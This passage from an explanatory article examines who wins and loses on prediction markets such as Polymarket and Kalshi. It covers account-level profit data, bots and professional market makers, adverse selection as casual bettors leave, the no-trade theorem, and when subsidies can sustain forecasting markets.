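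Past profit was also a weak guide to future profit. Jia and Sun followed 1,101 accounts they had selected as promising. Knowing whether an account made money one week reduced by 7.5% the error in predicting whether it would make money the next. After they excluded accounts with no gain or loss in the first week, the reduction was less than 1%.

Professionals also copy other traders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that high-volume and automated accounts appear to follow likely insiders in military markets. A casual bettor who copies one of these professionals may be betting after both the insider and the professional.

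### What the account records show

Three analyses of Polymarket accounts found that profits were highly concentrated.

| Source | What it covers | Accounts that lost money | Concentration of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akey and colleagues | 588 million trades since 2022 | 69% | Top 1% of profitable accounts made 76.5% |
| Jia and Sun | 1.5 million accounts, January to October 2026 | 69% | Top 1% of accounts made 89% |
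| CBS News | Bets on the November 2026 US midterm elections | More than half | Top 1% of accounts made 91%, about $23 million |

The 69% in the first row comes from BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, and the last row comes from CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. The first two rows differ partly because one covers the top 1% of profitable accounts and the other the top 1% of all accounts. Only about three accounts in ten were profitable, so the top 1% of those is a much smaller group.

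Blockport's *Most Polymarket Traders Lose Money; 0.04% Took $3.7B* reports that another analyst put the share of losing accounts at 84%. He adjusted for people who pay $1 to create a Yes and a No contract and then sell one or both. Counting the sale but not the original dollar makes these accounts look more profitable than they are.

Silverman and colleagues compared bots with other accounts. Following Della Vedova, they counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made at least 1,000 in total. From the start of 2025, bots gained $131 million as a group, and the other accounts lost the same amount. But most bots lost money, and most of the gain went to 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each. Among all accounts, over 100,000 lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as gained that much.

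Kalshi doesn't publish results by account. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) instead added up the results of takers in more than 400 million trades, from the exchange's launch in July 2021 to 15 May 2026. Takers lost an estimated $583.5 million, including $371.6 million on sports. Complex contracts, mostly bets that pay only if several events all happen, cost them over $100 million.

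The institute, a think tank, treats every taker as an ordinary user, but bots that trade against outdated quotes are also takers, as were the agents in Prediction Arena. The $583.5 million loss is the total for all takers, so ordinary takers lost more than that if professional takers made money, and less if professional takers lost money.

The institute also argues that people do worse on prediction markets than in other forms of gambling. It cites a study in which the median user lost 8% of the money staked on prediction markets and 5% at sportsbooks, and notes that the average Nevada slot machine keeps 6.55%. The slot-machine figure is an average over all the money played, while the 8% describes the typical user, whose bets are small. Kalshi's takers lost $583.5 million on $32 billion of volume, an average of 1.8% if that volume measures dollars staked. The typical user may therefore lose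 a larger share than a slot machine keeps, even though takers as a group lose a smaller share.

### Are casual bettors being exploited?

A high share of losing accounts is weak evidence of exploitation, because it can arise in a fair market. If 100 people each buy a different 5-cent contract that has a 5% chance of paying, about 95 of them will lose. Most people also lose at slot machines, where bots play no part. Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* notes that regulators have found the same for years among ordinary people who trade with borrowed money.

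The concentration of profits is less surprising given how concentrated trading is. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues found that 1% of Polymarket accounts did 79% of the trading by value. Accounts that bet far more than others will have most of the large gains and most of the large losses, even if they are no more skilful.

One person can also hold several accounts, so someone who bets on Yes with one account and No with another will appear as both a winner and a loser. A survey avoids this problem by asking people directly, but it depends on their memory and honesty. Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026) reports a survey result consistent with the account data.

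Sorting accounts by their number of trades creates a further bias. A bot that loses its money after 300 trades never reaches 1,000, so it may count as a casual bettor. Bots that trade long enough to be recognised are more likely to be successful, so bots as a group look more successful than they are.

Evidence about prices is stronger, because it shows who pays too much. Davis-Diver, in a 2026 article for *The American Prospect*, cites a study in which Kalshi's takers lost an average of 1.12% per trade and makers gained as much. Early on, before professional makers arrived, takers had gained at makers' expense. The reversal fits the view that professionals made the market worse for ordinary users, but their arrival may not be the only cause, because many new users also joined around the 2024 election.

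Kalshi's description of its market also raises a question of honesty, regardless of how much anyone loses. Kalshi advertises that other users set its odds, and says it has no "house" that profits when customers lose. Davis-Diver points out that many of those users are trading firms and that one market maker, Kalshi Trading, is affiliated with the exchange. A customer who believes the opponent is another fan may bet more money or take less care than one who knows it is a Wall Street firm.

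None of this shows that language-model agents take money from casual bettors. The agents that researchers have tracked betting real money mostly lost it, so agents may well be among the losers too. Language models could still help the winners indirectly. The Roosevelt Institute mentions a trading firm, described by the *Wall Street Journal*, that spends more than $200,000 a year on data, servers and AI coding agents.

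### The exchanges' reply

Kalshi replies that share and commodity markets also use market makers to keep trading possible. In an obscure market with no other offers, a market maker that offers to buy at 48 cents and sell at 52 lets people bet who otherwise couldn't. Sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who keep winning, but Polymarket doesn't, so skilled traders can correct its prices. Chepkova reports in *Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds* that a Polymarket contract priced at 35 cents pays out about 35% of the time, so the average buyer pays close to a fair price.

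However, makers can improve prices and still keep most of the benefit. Kalshi gives its makers discounts, rebates, a share of fees and a tool that cancels their orders if they lose their connection. It acknowledges in its membership agreement that such tools may give makers an advantage over other members. Makers will pass these benefits on through narrower spreads if they compete hard, and will otherwise keep them as profit. Flutter, the owner of the sportsbook FanDuel, expected to earn about $50 million from making markets on prediction exchanges in 2026. Its finance chief said he expected most of the money in the industry to be in market making, which suggests he did not expect competition to remove the profits soon.

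Researchers could test the exchanges' claim by comparing spreads and takers' losses in similar contracts with and without a professional maker. Outsiders can't easily do this on Kalshi, which mostly doesn't disclose who its makers are. Public access to detailed results also ended in May 2026, when Kalshi's data partner Dune began charging $40,000 for them.

### When casual bettors leave

Leaving may be the best choice for people who lose money betting, but it makes the market worse for those who stay. *Kalshi's favorite lie*, a post on the gambling blog howgamblingworks, compares professional market makers to the professionals in a poker room, who help keep the tables busy but depend on weaker players' money.

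The adverse selection example from the first section shows what happens as those players leave. An event has a 50% chance of happening, and for every taker who already knows the outcome, there are some takers who know nothing.

| Uninformed takers for each informed one | Maker's break-even bid and ask | Uninformed taker's average loss | Informed taker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 and 55 cents | 5 cents | 45 cents |
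| 4 | 40 and 60 cents | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| 1 | 25 and 75 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| 0 | 0 and 100 cents | no trade | no trade |

Each departure makes betting more expensive for the remaining casual bettors, which gives them more reason to leave. Informed traders also earn less. Once the last uninformed bettor has left, the market maker can break even only by quoting prices at which nobody wants to trade.

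Zang and colleagues argue that betting exchanges are especially exposed to this because betting contracts have hardly any use beyond the bet itself. People also trade shares to own part of a company and currencies to pay for things, which are reasons unrelated to private information. In their model, market makers protect themselves by posting prices outside the range of values a contract could take after news. If news could move a contract's value anywhere between 40 and 60 cents, the maker bids below 40 and asks above 60. Informed traders then have no reason to accept either price, and the maker earns money only from people who overpay. If those people leave, the maker has no income and therefore no reason to stay.

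Many markets are already thin. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's US congressional races and found that 87% held less than $10,000. Ten accounts did 17% of Polymarket's trading on these races.

Prices might stay at least as accurate if casual bettors left. Qin and Yang found that Polymarket markets with wide spreads had smaller forecast errors, which they attribute to specialists trading there without many casual bettors. Another possible explanation is that many of these markets are about events that almost certainly won't happen, which are easy to forecast and attract little trading, whoever takes part. The finding also covers only markets where specialists still found someone to trade with.

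### Why informed traders can't live off one another

In 1982, the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that private information alone gives rational people no reason to trade, which is the general result behind Hanson's argument against betting. Their no-trade theorem assumes that traders started with the same beliefs and have already made every trade that was worthwhile for other reasons, such as insurance. It also assumes that everyone knows that everyone else is willing to accept the deal, and knows that the others know it.

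For a simple bet, the proof is short. Each side accepts only when, given its own information, it doesn't expect to lose on average, so across all the situations in which both would accept, neither side expects a loss. But one side's gain is the other's loss, and both started with the same beliefs, so their expected gains must add up to zero. Each side's expected gain is therefore zero, and anyone who dislikes risk will decline the bet. If the exchange charges a fee, the expected gains add up to less than zero, and at least one side will refuse.

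The informed traders in the table above avoid this result only because other people trade for different reasons. Some enjoy backing a team, some are overconfident, and a few want insurance. Davis-Diver describes a California goat farmer whose labour costs would jump if a legal exemption expired. The farmer arranged a contract through Kalshi that pays $500,000 if lawmakers don't change the law by 1 October, with the trading firm Susquehanna on the other side. The farmer may lose money on average and still be better off, as with fire insurance. The statistics on losing customers also include losses of this kind, though they are probably a tiny part of the total.

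Agents that trade only for profit have none of these reasons, and copies of one model start with nearly the same beliefs. If they were perfectly rational, they would not bet against each other. Actual agents do, as in Maresca's sandbox, so they could keep a market active for a while after people had left. But they could win money only from one another, and as a group they would lose the fees and the cost of running the models. Owners with real money at stake would have good reason to switch them off.

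### When subsidies can replace the missing bettors

A subsidy avoids the no-trade result because the traders' gains no longer have to add up to zero. In an order book, the exchange could pay makers to keep quoting. The payment needed to hold the quotes in the table at 45 and 55 cents depends on the number of uninformed takers for each informed one. It is zero with nine, 5 cents a trade with four, 20 cents with one, and 45 cents with none. The subsidy ends up with the informed traders, who replace the casual bettors as the sponsor's responsibility.

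A formula such as the LMSR limits the sponsor's loss, but the subsidy still has to cover the cost of research. Suppose the price is 50%, and research costing $50 would reveal whether the event's chance is 60% or 40%. With b = 100, the researcher would earn only about $2 by correcting the price. To make the research worthwhile, the sponsor has to raise b to nearly 2,500. Its average loss is then about $50, but it must be able to cover a loss of up to $1,720. If the research would settle the question completely, a b of 72 is enough, and the sponsor pays $50.

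Casual bettors would reduce the sponsor's cost if they stayed, because the sponsor gains when they push the price away from the truth and nobody corrects it. In Zang and colleagues' model, a pricing formula and an order book run side by side, and informed traders use the formula. The sponsor loses money to these traders but recovers part of it from people who overpay, and bears the whole loss if those people leave.

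Subsidies can therefore replace casual bettors when a sponsor values a forecast at more than the cost of rewarding the research behind it. A health agency, for example, might subsidise a market on the size of the next flu season. Subsidising a five-minute Bitcoin contract would make little sense because most of the money would go to the bot that read Bitcoin's price first. The sponsor could have read the same price for free.
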